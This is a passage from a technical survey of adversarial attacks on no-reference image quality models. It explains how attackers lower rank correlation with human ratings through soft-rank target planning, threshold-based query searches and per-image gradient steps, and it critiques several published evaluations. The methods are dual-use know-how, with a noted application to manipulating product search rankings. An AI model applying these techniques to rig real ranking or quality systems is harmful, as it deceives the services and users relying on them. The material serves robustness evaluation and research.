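As with robust accuracy, the SROCC after any one attack is only an upper bound on the worst case, the lowest SROCC that any set of permitted perturbations can produce. In the *BiRQA* table, for example, the undefended model's SROCC was 0.350 under AutoAttack but 0.295 under the Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget, so 0.350 can't be its worst case.

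The bound can be loose for the same reasons as in classification, such as a poor step size or a misleading gradient. For SROCC it can also be loose when the score attack works perfectly. In the example with P, Q and R, an attacker who raises every score by the full 12 points gets 72, 62 and 52. No score can go higher, but the order is unchanged, so SROCC is still 1, while the true worst case is −1.

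A stronger score attack may even give a higher SROCC than a weaker one, because a weak attack that succeeds on only some images changes the ranking, while a perfect attack may raise all the scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking intact.

*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) tested defences for seven no-reference models and measured both score changes and SROCC. The attacks only raised scores. Without a defence, the attacks changed scores by an average of 60% of the model's range and lowered SROCC with human ratings from 0.748 to 0.453. The table shows four defences that process the image before the model scores it. In the adaptive tests, the attacker used gradients through the defence as well as the model.

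| Defence | Score change, non-adaptive | Score change, adaptive | SROCC, non-adaptive | SROCC, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the image | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.710 | 0.356 |
| Adding random noise | 16.8% | 55.7% | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| MPRNet, a restoration network | 13.1% | 54.6% | 0.562 | 0.517 |
| Median blur | 16.9% | 59.5% | 0.424 | 0.416 |

The researchers write that adaptive attacks were much more successful by the score measure but that SROCC showed no such pattern. Their description slightly understates the effect, since SROCC was lower under the adaptive attacks for all 15 defences that had both results. But the size of the drop was barely related to the size of the score change. For the last three defences in the table, adaptation increased the score change by about 39 to 43 percentage points, while SROCC fell by 0.126, 0.045 and 0.008. An evaluator who saw only the SROCC for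 median blur might conclude that the adaptive attack had failed.

An evaluator can often tighten the bound without computing new perturbations. If four attacks have each produced a version of every image, any set containing one version of each image also stays within the budget. The evaluator can search for the set with the lowest SROCC using only the stored scores. Including the clean images and the results of attacks that lower scores gives the evaluator more versions to choose from. Robust accuracy doesn't require this search, because the worst set consists of the worst result for each input.

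### A test on 24 images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used Spearman's rank correlation (SROCC) because image quality is relative. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, they call it "difficult (or even pointless)" to define an attack's success on a single image.

They also questioned whether staying within a pixel budget leaves image quality unchanged. In classification, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 rarely changes what an image shows, but in quality assessment the noise can itself be a visible defect, as an example in their paper shows at the same budget. They therefore asked people to check the perturbed images.

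The attack maximises

$$-D(x,x_0)+\lambda\,\big(f(x)-\text{MOS}(x_0)\big)^2 ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $D$ is a full-reference measure of visible difference and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For each image they tried 32 values of $\lambda$. Fifteen viewers then compared each result with the original. The researchers kept the image that changed the predicted score most among those that viewers failed to distinguish from the original at least 75% of the time. Nearly all the pixel changes in these images were below 4/255.

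They repeated this for 12 photographs, four quality models and four choices of $D$. For each combination of model and $D$, they computed SROCC with MOS over the 12 originals and their 12 adversarial versions. Each adversarial version has the same MOS as its original, since people could not tell them apart.

All four models had an SROCC above 0.9 on the originals. With the adversarial versions included, SROCC fell to between 0.01 and 0.24 for three models and to between −0.10 and −0.18 for the fourth, a deep network called UNIQUE. Adversarial images made for one model affected the others much less, leaving their SROCC between 0.61 and 0.98.

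These drops are more severe than they look, because half the images in each set are clean. If a model ranks the 12 originals perfectly, SROCC over the 24 images can't fall below about −0.38, even if the attacker can give each adversarial version any score. The squared term also rewards changes in either direction. Zhang and colleagues found that poor images' scores were easier to raise and good images' scores were easier to lower, and moving scores in those directions damages the ranking more than raising them all would.

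The small sample limits finer comparisons. Results for the CORNIA model ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 depending on the choice of $D$. With 24 images, changing the rank of one can move SROCC by up to about 0.24, so a single image could account for the whole difference.

### What quality benchmarks report

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, attacked 15 quality models and reported five measures, none of which is a rank correlation. The online version by Lomonosov Moscow State University (MSU) now covers more than 40 models and nine attacks. According to its MSU methodology page, it uses the same five measures:

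- Absolute gain is the average rise in score.
- Relative gain divides each rise by the clean score plus one before averaging.
- The robustness score, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the average logarithm of the largest possible score change divided by the actual change. In the benchmark's version, with logarithms to base 10, an image whose score moves by a tenth of the possible amount contributes 1, and one that moves by the full amount contributes 0.
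- The Wasserstein and energy scores measure how far the distribution of scores has shifted.

The Wasserstein and energy scores ignore which image received which score. If an attack swapped the scores of the best and worst images, the second-best and second-worst, and so on, the set of scores would stay the same. The absolute gain, Wasserstein score and energy score would therefore all be zero, even though SROCC had fallen to −1. Adding 15 points to every score would make all three nonzero without changing the order of the images.

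These measures suit the threat that Antsiferova and colleagues had in mind. People who tune a video encoder to a quality model, or who want their pictures to rank higher in a search engine, try to raise scores. But the measures can't be used to tell whether a model would still rank a dataset correctly under attack.

*Guardians of Image Quality* reports SROCC with human ratings, and its published version, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025), covers 30 defences and nine models. Its correlations are weaker evidence when they come from fewer images, because each image can then change SROCC more. In the 2024 version, the main set had 1,000 images, so one image could change SROCC by at most 0.006. The tests with black-box attacks used 50 images, which raises that limit to 0.12. The tests of defences with mathematical guarantees used ten, so one image could change SROCC by 0.55. Averaging over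 models and attacks reduces some of the noise, but every average in those tests still depends on the same ten photographs.

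## A gradient attack on rank correlation: soft ranks and target scores

An attacker can't get a gradient from SROCC because exact ranks change only in jumps. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang and colleagues get around this with a two-stage attack. First, the attacker picks a target score for every image in the set, using soft ranks, which are continuous approximations of ranks. Then the attacker changes each image separately to bring the model's score close to its target. Yang and colleagues call this the SROCC-MSE attack because it optimises SROCC and mean squared error (MSE).

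### Soft ranks as a projection

The soft ranks come from Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. They treat a list of ranks as a point in space. Two items have only two possible lists, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and every point on the segment between them is a compromise. For $N$ items there are $N!$ lists, and the smallest convex shape that contains them all is the permutahedron, written $\mathcal P$ here. The soft ranks of the scores $s$ are the point of $\mathcal P$ nearest to $-s/\beta$:

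$$r^{\beta}(s)=\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal P}\ \frac12\Big\|z+\frac{s}{\beta}\Big\|^2 .$$

The minus sign gives the highest score the lowest rank number. The smoothing parameter $\beta$ controls how much the soft ranks can differ from the exact ranks.

If two images' scores differ by $g$ and $g$ is less than $\beta$, the higher-scoring image gets the soft rank $1.5-g/(2\beta)$ and the other gets $1.5+g/(2\beta)$. For scores of 62 and 60 and $\beta=4$, the soft ranks are 1.25 and 1.75. Raising the first score to 63 changes them to 1.125 and 1.875, so the attacker can see the effect of a small change. If $g$ is at least $\beta$, the nearest point is a corner of the shape and the soft ranks are exactly 1 and 2.

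For a longer list, the projection sorts the scores and groups neighbours into blocks. Two neighbours less than $\beta$ apart always share a block, and a block may then absorb others. If a block $B$ has the average score $\bar s_B$ and its places in the ranking average $\bar k_B$, an image $i$ in that block gets

$$r_i^{\beta}=\bar k_B+\frac{\bar s_B-s_i}{\beta}.$$

An image alone in its block keeps its exact rank.

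Blondel and colleagues trained models with soft ranks to raise Spearman's coefficient. On 21 datasets for predicting rankings, adding soft ranks to a linear model improved the coefficient on 15, made little difference on four and lowered it on two. An attacker uses the same gradient with the opposite sign to lower the coefficient.

### Too little smoothing leaves the gradient at zero

Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks equal the exact ranks whenever $\beta$ is no larger than the smallest gap between two scores. The soft ranks are then as flat as the exact ranks, so they give an attacker no useful gradient.

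The five invented images from the background section show the trade-off. The smallest gap between their scores is 2 points.

| Image | Rank by MOS | Model's score | Soft rank, $\beta\le2$ | Soft rank, $\beta=3$ | Soft rank, $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 66 | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| C | 3 | 62 | 2 | 2.17 | 2.43 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| D | 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 3.60 |
| E | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 4.43 |

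Let $m_j$ be image $j$'s rank by MOS, $e_j=r_j^\beta-m_j$ its rank error, and $\bar e_B$ the average error in its block. Putting soft ranks into the simplified formula for SROCC gives the derivative

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{SROCC}^\beta}{\partial s_j}=\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)\,\beta}\,\big(e_j-\bar e_B\big).$$

With $\beta\le2$, every image is alone in its block, so $e_j=\bar e_B$ and every derivative is zero.

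With $\beta=3$, only B and C have a gradient. An attacker who wants to lower SROCC reduces B's score and raises C's, but once the scores are 3 points apart, at 59.5 and 62.5, the block splits and the gradient vanishes. The order is unchanged, and SROCC is still 0.9.

With $\beta=6$, all five images form one block. Following the gradient now lowers the scores of A and B and raises those of C, D and E, which are the right directions for reversing the human order. But as $\beta$ grows, all the soft ranks move towards the average rank, and the soft coefficient approximates the real one less accurately.

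### Other differentiable ways to rank

An attacker can also train a network to do the ranking. In *SoDeep*, Engilberge, Chevallier and colleagues (2019) generated random lists of numbers, sorted them to get their exact ranks, and trained networks to predict those ranks. An attacker can place the trained network between a model's scores and a Spearman loss to pass gradients back to the scores. Their best version, a recurrent network that reads the list in both directions, had a test error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0120 for a convolutional network. The predicted ranks may be less accurate if the real scores are distributed differently from the training lists.

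They compared these networks with a formula that needs no training and counts how many other scores are higher:

$$r_i\approx1+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(s_j-s_i)}} .$$

Its test error was 0.0350 with $\lambda=10$. The parameter $\lambda$ creates the same trade-off as $\beta$. If two scores are 2 points apart and $\lambda$ is 10, the derivative of their comparison is only about $2\times10^{-8}$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a useful gradient but less accurate ranks.

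Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, optimised Spearman's coefficient through a third method, a sorting network with differentiable swaps. They wanted a training loss that orders a model's outputs the same way as an evaluation measure. In their tests the approximation error was negligible, and the coefficient came very close to its optimum. But a rank objective constrains only the order of the values, and the learned loss's gradients changed rapidly, so they had to add a penalty to keep the gradients steady.

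Soft ranks remain in use. *XicorAttention* (2025) uses the version by Blondel and colleagues to compute a rank-based correlation inside a time-series model. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a pair of software libraries, compares six soft sorting methods and adds a new variant of the permutahedron projection that cannot use the original fast algorithm. Speed matters for long lists. In tests by Blondel and colleagues on batches of 128 lists, list length hardly affected their method's running time, while comparing all pairs ran out of memory at 3,000 items per list. Any of these methods is fast enough for an attack on a few hundred images.

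### Stage one: choosing the target scores

Yang and colleagues use the projection by Blondel and colleagues. Let $s$ be the model's scores for the clean images and $\tilde s$ the candidate targets. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde s}\ \text{SROCC}^{\beta}(\tilde s,s)-\lambda_{\text{Var}}\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)-\lambda_{\text{MSE}}\operatorname{MSE}(\tilde s,s).$$

The first term lowers the rank correlation between targets and clean scores, and the last rewards large score changes. This problem has one variable per image, so 232 images give 232 variables instead of millions of pixel values. Yang and colleagues ran 100,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser.

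The optimiser cannot start exactly at the clean scores because SROCC is at its maximum there and MSE is at its minimum, so both terms have zero gradient. The variance term has a nonzero gradient, but it only pushes the scores apart in their existing order.

The attack needs the variance term because the second stage can't hit its targets exactly. Yang and colleagues give an example with three images whose clean scores are 3, 2 and 1. Targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 reverse the order, so the planned SROCC is −1. Suppose the altered images actually score 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98. Every score is within 0.03 of its target, but the images are back in their original order and SROCC is 1. With targets of 0, 3.99 and 5.01, the order stays reversed as long as every score is less than 0.51 from its target, which is half the smallest gap between targets.

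However, high variance does not always ensure such gaps. On a scale from 0 to 100, the targets 0, 0 and 100 have a higher variance than 0, 50 and 100, even though two of them are tied. The MSE term also favours the ends of the scale.

The weights make this more than a theoretical worry. For three of their four models, Yang and colleagues set both weights to 0.0001. Take clean scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and compare two plans:

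| Plan | MSE | Variance | SROCC with clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half to 0, lower half to 100 | 5,833 | 2,500 | −0.87 |
| Reversed order, evenly spaced | 3,333 | 833 | −1 |

The first plan gains about 0.42 on the two weighted terms and loses 0.13 on SROCC, so it is the better plan under this objective. An attacker who cares about the ranking alone could skip the optimisation and assign evenly spaced targets in reverse order. Soft ranks are useful when the attacker has to balance the ranking against another aim, such as large score changes.

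Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the smoothing parameter on HyperIQA, one of the four models. The third column gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the targets and the clean scores, and the last gives the difference between the soft and the exact SROCC.

| $\beta$ | Soft SROCC | RMSE | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.504 | 27.8 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | −0.769 | 48.7 | 0.046 |
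| 0.6 | −0.866 | 70.2 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 | −0.830 | 71.0 | 0.067 |
| 1.0 | −0.832 | 71.0 | 0.067 |

With $\beta=0.2$, the optimiser was still far from a negative correlation after 100,000 steps, even though this approximation was the most accurate of the five. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse gradients, meaning that most scores have a derivative of zero. That is plausible, since 232 evenly spread scores would be 0.43 points apart, so each would be alone in its block at $\beta=0.2$, while all would share one block at $\beta=0.6$. The main experiments used $\beta=1$, which did slightly worse than 0.6 in this test.

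### Stage two: moving each image to its target

The attacker now has a separate problem for each image $x_j$ with its target $s_j^*$. Starting from the clean image, each step is

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_j}\big(f(x_j)-s_j^*\big)^2\Big),$$

and the attacker then clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. This is PGD without a random start and with a different loss. If the score is above its target, the step lowers the score, and if it is below, the step raises it.

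Yang and colleagues used ten steps and set both the budget and the step size to 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel value starts at its original value and moves by the full budget at each step, it can only be the original or the original plus or minus 0.005, except where it reaches the limits at black and white.

Such large steps work well for a target at the end of the scale, because the attack never has to reverse direction. For a target in the middle, one step may overshoot. The gradient then reverses, and most pixel values may return to where they started. The published procedure also returns the last image instead of the one whose score came closest to its target. Taking smaller steps and keeping the best image might bring the scores closer to their targets without more queries or a larger budget.

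### Results on four quality models

The tests used the 232 CLIVE photographs held out from training. Yang and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier ones that aim to change scores. The table gives SROCC with MOS, where lower values mean a stronger attack, and the average number of places an image moved in the model's ranking.

| Model | SROCC, clean | SROCC, best earlier attack | SROCC, two-stage attack | Places moved, two-stage attack |
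|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.868 | −0.061 | −0.716 | 110.2 |
| HyperIQA | 0.879 | 0.332 | −0.494 | 106.3 |
| MANIQA | 0.827 | 0.141 | −0.439 | 110.3 |
| LIQE | 0.874 | 0.195 | −0.526 | 112.5 |

The earlier attacks removed most of the correlation with human judgement, but made it negative only for DBCNN, and only slightly. The two-stage attack made all four models rank the photographs in roughly the opposite order to human judgement.

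The results on MANIQA are the clearest evidence that coordinating the images matters. The two-stage attack and the strongest earlier attack, the perceptual attack by Zhang and colleagues, both moved MANIQA's scores by an average of 29.8 points. But the perceptual attack left SROCC at 0.141, while the two-stage attack brought it to −0.439.

The perturbations were also small. On LPIPS, which here measures the visible difference between two images, the two-stage attack scored 0.003 or 0.004 on every model. On HyperIQA, the best earlier attack, which adds the same pattern to every photograph, scored 0.248. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the check with human viewers, but a change of about one brightness level per pixel is hard to see.

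The average rank change makes the attack look closer to perfect than it is. For 232 images, the maximum is 116 places, and an attack reaches it by moving every image to the other half of the ranking. A complete reversal does this, but so does the half-swap from the previous section, which gives an SROCC of only −0.5. LIQE had the largest average rank change, 112.5 places, but its SROCC with MOS fell only to −0.526. On DBCNN, the images moved slightly less, but SROCC fell further, to −0.716.

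A complete reversal would have given −0.868 for DBCNN and −0.827 for MANIQA, so the attack achieved about 82% of a full reversal on DBCNN and 53% on MANIQA.

### Where the attack falls short of its targets

To measure how much each stage contributes to this shortfall, Yang and colleagues correlated both the target scores and the attacked scores with the clean scores. On DBCNN, the attacked scores had an SROCC of about −0.80, only 0.04 above that of the target scores. Most of the distance from −1 therefore came from the target scores, as expected from an objective that gives up some negative correlation for larger score changes.

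The attack on MANIQA fell short for a different reason. Many of the targets were close to 0, but the altered images scored between 5 and 60. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness. Unreachable targets don't help a rank attack, because many scores then cluster at the edge of the reachable range in an order the attacker didn't choose. An attacker could first find how far the budget lets each image's score move up and down, then choose targets within those limits. This would better test whether MANIQA's ranking is harder to reverse or the targets were badly chosen.

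Kendall's coefficient was harder to attack because it depends on the order of each of the 26,796 pairs of images, and a small error in a score can reverse many close pairs. On HyperIQA, MANIQA and LIQE, the achieved value was up to 0.4 above the planned one. SROCC is less affected because exchanging two neighbours changes each one's rank by only one place. If an attack swaps the top and bottom halves of the ranking and leaves the order within each half random, SROCC is about −0.75 but Kendall's coefficient is only about −0.5.

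Yang and colleagues also tried replacing SROCC in the objective with Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients. Pearson's worked well, unsurprisingly, since it uses no ranks and already has a gradient. Kendall's worked less well. They attribute this to the approximation of the sign function, which indicates only which image in a pair has the higher score. A smooth approximation has to be steep near zero to be accurate, and it is then nearly flat everywhere else, where most pairs fall.

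In another test, the attack aimed for a chosen SROCC instead of the lowest one and came reasonably close. An attacker who controls the images that a recommendation system ranks could use this to impose a particular order on them.

### Errors in the preprint

The update step in the attack's published algorithm needs correcting before reuse, because it adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the squared distance to the target. The equation in the paper's text subtracts the sign, as above, and the close match between planned and achieved scores on DBCNN suggests that the experiments did too.

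The results table also appears to swap the clean values of Kendall's and Pearson's coefficients. For DBCNN, it lists 0.889 for Kendall's coefficient, 0.686 for Pearson's and 0.868 for SROCC. Kendall's coefficient is normally well below SROCC on such data, while Pearson's is close to it. The other three models show the same pattern. The SROCC values are unaffected.

A third problem is that a result of the smoothing test does not match the simplified formula. Two soft ranks differ by at most the difference between their scores divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and targets between 0 and 100, the soft ranks of 232 images therefore span at most 100 places, and the formula cannot give a soft SROCC below about −0.43, but the paper reports −0.832. The experiments may have rescaled the scores, allowed targets outside the range, or computed Pearson's coefficient from the soft ranks. Until someone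 checks the code, the comparison between small and large values of $\beta$ is more reliable than the reported correlations.

### A first-order attack that controls the whole set

These results show that the lack of a useful gradient in SROCC does not protect a quality model, since an attacker can choose the ranking first and then use the model's gradient on each image. A per-image attack that leaves SROCC near zero may be far from the worst case.

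The comparison lacks a simpler control: an attack that lowers every score above the median and raises every score below it, using the same ten steps and the same budget. Swapping the halves would give an SROCC with the clean scores of about −0.5 if the order within each half stayed the same, and about −0.75 if it became random. The two-stage attack did better on DBCNN, with −0.80. On the other three models, its SROCC with MOS was between −0.44 and −0.53, and the simpler attack might have done as well. Comparing the two-stage attack with the four earlier attacks doesn't settle this, because they differ from it in budget and search method as well as aim.

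SEGA, the 2025 transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, comes close to this control but has no access to the target's gradients. It lowers scores above 50 and raises the others. It takes a single step of 0.03, six times the budget of the two-stage attack, along a gradient averaged over three substitute models and ten noisy copies of the image for each. On CLIVE, it reduced the SROCC between DBCNN's scores before and after the attack to 0.562. On KonIQ-10k, a larger set of photographs, it moved LIQE's scores by an average of 22.1 points but left SROCC at 0.809. SEGA still targets the score change on each image separately, and SROCC stayed well above zero in every test.

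The two-stage attack is still a first-order attack and needs white-box access. Its second stage follows the model's gradient, so gradient masking would stop it as it stops PGD, even if the target scores were perfect. None of the four models had a defence, so the tests do not measure how the attack performs when the gradient is misleading.

The attack also requires control of the whole set. The target for one photograph depends on the clean scores of the other 231, and the reported correlations are for an attacker who can alter all 232 photographs. This suits an evaluator with a fixed test set better than someone who uploads a few pictures to a large service.

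Like the per-image attacks, this attack gives only an upper bound on the worst case. The lowest SROCC that the budget allows is between −1 and −0.716 for DBCNN, and between −1 and −0.439 for MANIQA.

The first stage uses only the clean scores, which anyone who can query the model can obtain. An attacker without gradients can therefore choose the same targets and needs a different method only for the second stage.

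## Attacking rankings through queries alone

Without gradients, an attacker who has planned a new ranking has to search for perturbed images that produce it using only the model's outputs. SROCC is a poor guide for that search, so the published query attacks use a quantity that responds to small changes instead.

### What one query reveals about SROCC

An attacker who perturbs all 232 CLIVE test photographs at once needs 232 queries to measure the new SROCC, because the model scores one image per query. Measuring it 10,000 times takes 2.32 million queries.

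If the attacker stores the scores, evaluating a change to one image takes only one new query, because the attacker can recompute SROCC from that image's new score and the stored scores of the other 231.

But that one query usually leaves SROCC unchanged. If neighbouring scores are 0.43 points apart and a random change shifts one of them by 0.05 points, the image passes a neighbour only about 12% of the time. Otherwise the attacker cannot tell from SROCC whether the change helped, although the score returned by the same query always shows which way the score moved. Even a large change in one image's rank can move SROCC by at most $6/(N+1)$, or 0.026 here.

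Random noise can also have little effect on quality scores, even when it is easy to see. In *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, Yang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In 500 trials, the noise changed a classifier's label 92.6% of the time. The same noise moved HyperIQA's quality score by an average of only 2.09 points out of 100.

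Estimating one gradient for the whole set is also less accurate than estimating each image's score gradient separately. Suppose the attacker replaces SROCC with a smooth approximation and probes $q$ random directions, each of which changes all $N$ images. With $d$ values per image, the estimate has a cosine of about $\sqrt{q/(Nd)}$ with the true gradient. Using the same queries to estimate the gradients separately gives a cosine of about $\sqrt{q/d}$, which is $\sqrt N$ times higher. For 232 images of 150,528 values and 100 directions, both methods take 46,400 queries, but the cosine is 0.0017 for the joint estimate and 0.026 for the separate ones. The joint estimate is worse because it combines the 232 scores into one number, which doesn't show which image caused the change.

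It therefore makes sense to decide first which way each score should move, and then to search on each image separately.

### Lowering high scores and raising low ones

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, use a simple rule to choose the directions. If an image's clean score is above the middle of the scale, the attack tries to lower it, and otherwise it tries to raise it. With scores from 0 to 10, the attacker minimises

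$$L(\tilde x)=\begin{cases} f(\tilde x) & \text{if } f(x)>5,\\ -f(\tilde x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde x$ the perturbed one.

The search works much like Square Attack, but instead of starting with stripes, it starts by randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 3/255, and each proposal changes more than one square. Two squares worked best for most models, and eight worked best for LIQE.

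Ran and colleagues attacked four models with a budget of 3/255 and 10,000 queries per image. Each test used 50 images, for a total of 500,000 queries. The datasets were LIVE, CSIQ and TID2013, which contain photographs with artificial distortions such as blur and compression.

They compared their loss with the squared difference between the attacked and clean scores, using the same search for both. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The score change is the share of the largest possible change that the attack achieved on average, and SROCC measures the rank correlation between the model's scores and MOS.

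| Model and dataset | Score change, squared error | Score change, two-way loss | SROCC, clean | SROCC, squared error | SROCC, two-way loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TReS, CSIQ | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.39 | −0.28 |
| LIQE, LIVE | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| UNIQUE, TID2013 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.41 |
| DBCNN, TID2013 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.86 | −0.24 | 0.33 |

In the first three rows, the two losses changed the scores by similar amounts, but the two-way loss damaged the ranking far more. Squared error increases when the score moves in either direction, so the first accepted step can commit the search to the wrong direction. Suppose an image scores 7 out of 10 and the first perturbation raises it to 7.1. The search then rejects a proposal that scores 6.95 because it is closer to the clean score, even though the score could fall by 7 points and rise by only 3.

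The last row is the only one of the twelve cases in which squared error produced the lower SROCC. Ran and colleagues overlook this result when they write that their loss did better on all four models. One image out of 50 can change SROCC by at most 0.12, so it can't explain a gap of 0.57. Randomness in the search can't explain the gap either, because SROCC varied by only about 0.01 over ten runs with different random seeds.

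Raising the budget from 2/255 to 5/255 increased the average score change on DBCNN from 0.25 to 0.38 of the maximum, but SROCC stayed between 0.33 and 0.37. The rule for choosing which way to push each score may be part of the problem. If most clean scores lie on the same side of the midpoint, the attack pushes most images the same way and leaves much of their order intact. Splitting the images at the median score would prevent this. But the two-way loss worked better than squared error for the other three models on the same dataset, so the midpoint is probably not the whole explanation.

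An older attack on video quality models uses each video's MOS to choose a target score. Ran and colleagues adapted it to images and found that it changed scores less than their own attack did in every test. On DBCNN with TID2013, however, it lowered SROCC to −0.49, while their attack lowered it only to 0.35 in the same comparison. For this model, the choice of target seems to have mattered more than how much the scores changed. On the other three models, the older attack did less damage to the ranking, and it had almost no effect on LIQE.

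More queries would probably lower some of these SROCC values. The paper plots progress for two tests on UNIQUE, and in both, the score changes were still growing when the search reached 10,000 queries.

### Moving thresholds

Yang and colleagues treat changing a score as a classification problem. They set a threshold some way from the clean score and count a perturbed image as a success if its score crosses it. This gives the attacker a boundary between success and failure, so SurFree, which searches along an arc, can look for the smallest change to the image that crosses the boundary.

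Scores run from 0 to 100, and the attack raises those of 50 or less and lowers the others. For an image with a clean score $s$ that the attacker wants to raise, the threshold is

$$s+\gamma\,(100-s),$$

and for one that the attacker wants to lower, it is $(1-\gamma)\,s$. The number $\gamma$ is the share of the available distance that the image must cover.

A distant threshold would be hard to reach in one step, so the attack uses up to 20 thresholds in turn and starts each search from the image that crossed the last one. The gap between thresholds adapts to the image. Take an image that scores 40:

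1. The first threshold has $\gamma=0.02$, which is a score of 41.2.
2. If a trial image scores above 42.4, the threshold was too easy. The attacker raises $\gamma$ to 0.03, or 41.8, and the next threshold will be 0.02 further on instead of 0.01.
3. If 200 trials fail to reach 41.2, the threshold was too hard. The attacker lowers $\gamma$ to 0.015, or 40.9, and the next gap will also be smaller.
4. If failed trials have reduced the gap below 0.0025, the attack stops early.

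The trial images need a good starting direction because random noise changes quality scores very little. Yang and colleagues take two sharp photographs and subtract a blurred copy from each, which leaves fine texture and isolated specks. They add this pattern to the attacked image at a random strength, but only along edges and in areas that attract the eye. SurFree then reduces the change as far as it can while the attack still succeeds, which leaves more of the permitted change for later thresholds.

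The attack keeps the change at each pixel within the just noticeable difference (JND), the largest change there that a viewer would not notice, as estimated by a model of human vision. The JND is typically larger in textured areas than in a clear sky.

The main tests allowed at most 8,000 queries per image. The table shows results for DBCNN on LIVE. The mean error is the average difference between a score and the MOS.

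| Version of the attack | SROCC with MOS | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.953 | 9.8 |
| Full method | 0.399 | 20.9 |
| Fixed thresholds | 0.885 | 15.2 |
| Raising every score | 0.880 | 20.5 |
| No visibility limit | −0.299 | 29.9 |

The clearest evidence that direction matters comes from two attacks with nearly the same mean error. SROCC falls to 0.399 when the attack moves high and low scores in opposite directions, but only to 0.880 when it raises every score.

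The fixed thresholds are a weaker control than they appear because they rise in steps of only 0.01. The twentieth threshold requires a score to move just 20% of the available distance, so an image that scores 40 only has to reach 52, and one that scores 80 only has to fall to 64. If the clean scores were evenly spread and every image ended exactly on its last threshold, the SROCC between the clean and attacked scores would still be about 0.94. The adaptive version can move scores much further in the same number of steps, so its advantage doesn't show that adapting the gap to each image is better than using larger fixed gaps.

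The strength of the attack also depends on the starting pattern. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with patterns from ten photographs, one at a time, and SROCC ranged from 0.412 to 0.649. They consider this variation small, but an evaluator who tried only the weakest pattern would have greatly overestimated the ranking's robustness.

The attack damaged the ranking more on CLIVE than on LIVE for all four models. On CLIVE, SROCC fell from 0.813 to 0.115 for DBCNN and from 0.714 to 0.067 for CONTRIQUE, another quality model. HyperIQA was the most resistant, with its SROCC falling from 0.976 to 0.833 on LIVE and from 0.854 to 0.406 on CLIVE.

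### A decision-based method that still needs scores

SurFree was designed for attackers who see only a label, but the threshold attack is score-based. The attacker needs the clean image's numerical score to choose the direction and set the first threshold, and each trial image's score to check whether it crossed the threshold. A service that only sorted photographs into "good" and "poor" would provide a single boundary that the attacker could not move.

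Turning the score into a yes-or-no outcome also discards information. With a threshold of 41.2, trial images that score 41.1 and 35 both count as failures, although the first misses by only 0.1. But a yes-or-no outcome lets the attacker use a binary search to find a small change that succeeds, which is useful when there is a strict limit on how visible the change can be.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with SimBA, which they adapted to change one colour value of one pixel at a time and to use the full score. SimBA left DBCNN's SROCC at 0.771 after 8,000 queries and 0.713 after 20,000. This comparison doesn't show which use of the score is better, because SimBA also lacked the texture patterns and made much less visible changes, with an LPIPS distance of 0.006 compared to 0.082 for the threshold attack. The clean SROCC in the SimBA comparison is also 0.916 instead of 0.953, so the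 conditions may have differed in other ways.

### Using the middle of the search as well as the end

Both attacks push each score as far as possible in one of two directions, so the attacker has little control over the order within the upper and lower halves of the ranking. The attacker can gain that control by using the queries already made.

Suppose four images have clean scores of 90, 70, 30 and 10, and the search can move each score by 60 points towards the opposite end. The final scores are 30, 10, 90 and 70, and their SROCC with the clean scores is −0.6. But the search on the second image probably passed through a version that scored about 40, and the search on the third through one that scored about 60. If the attacker uses those two versions instead, the scores are 30, 40, 60 and 70, which exactly reverses the original order and gives an SROCC of −1.

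This requires no further queries if the attacker has saved every version of each image and its score, because versions from one search can be combined in the same way as the results of several attacks. An attacker who has planned the target scores in advance can also stop each search as soon as the score reaches its target. That would be a query-based version of the SROCC-MSE attack, and images whose scores start close to their targets would need few queries.

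### Changing the order of search results

In some systems, a rank correlation can guide a query search directly. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on services that accept a photograph and return similar products. The attacker slightly changes the photograph so that $k$ chosen products appear in a chosen order. A seller might want this because customers click more often on products near the top of the list.

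The attacker sees only the first $N$ results and does not use their similarity scores. Zhou and colleagues measure success with what they call short-range ranking correlation:

$$\tau_S=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}.$$

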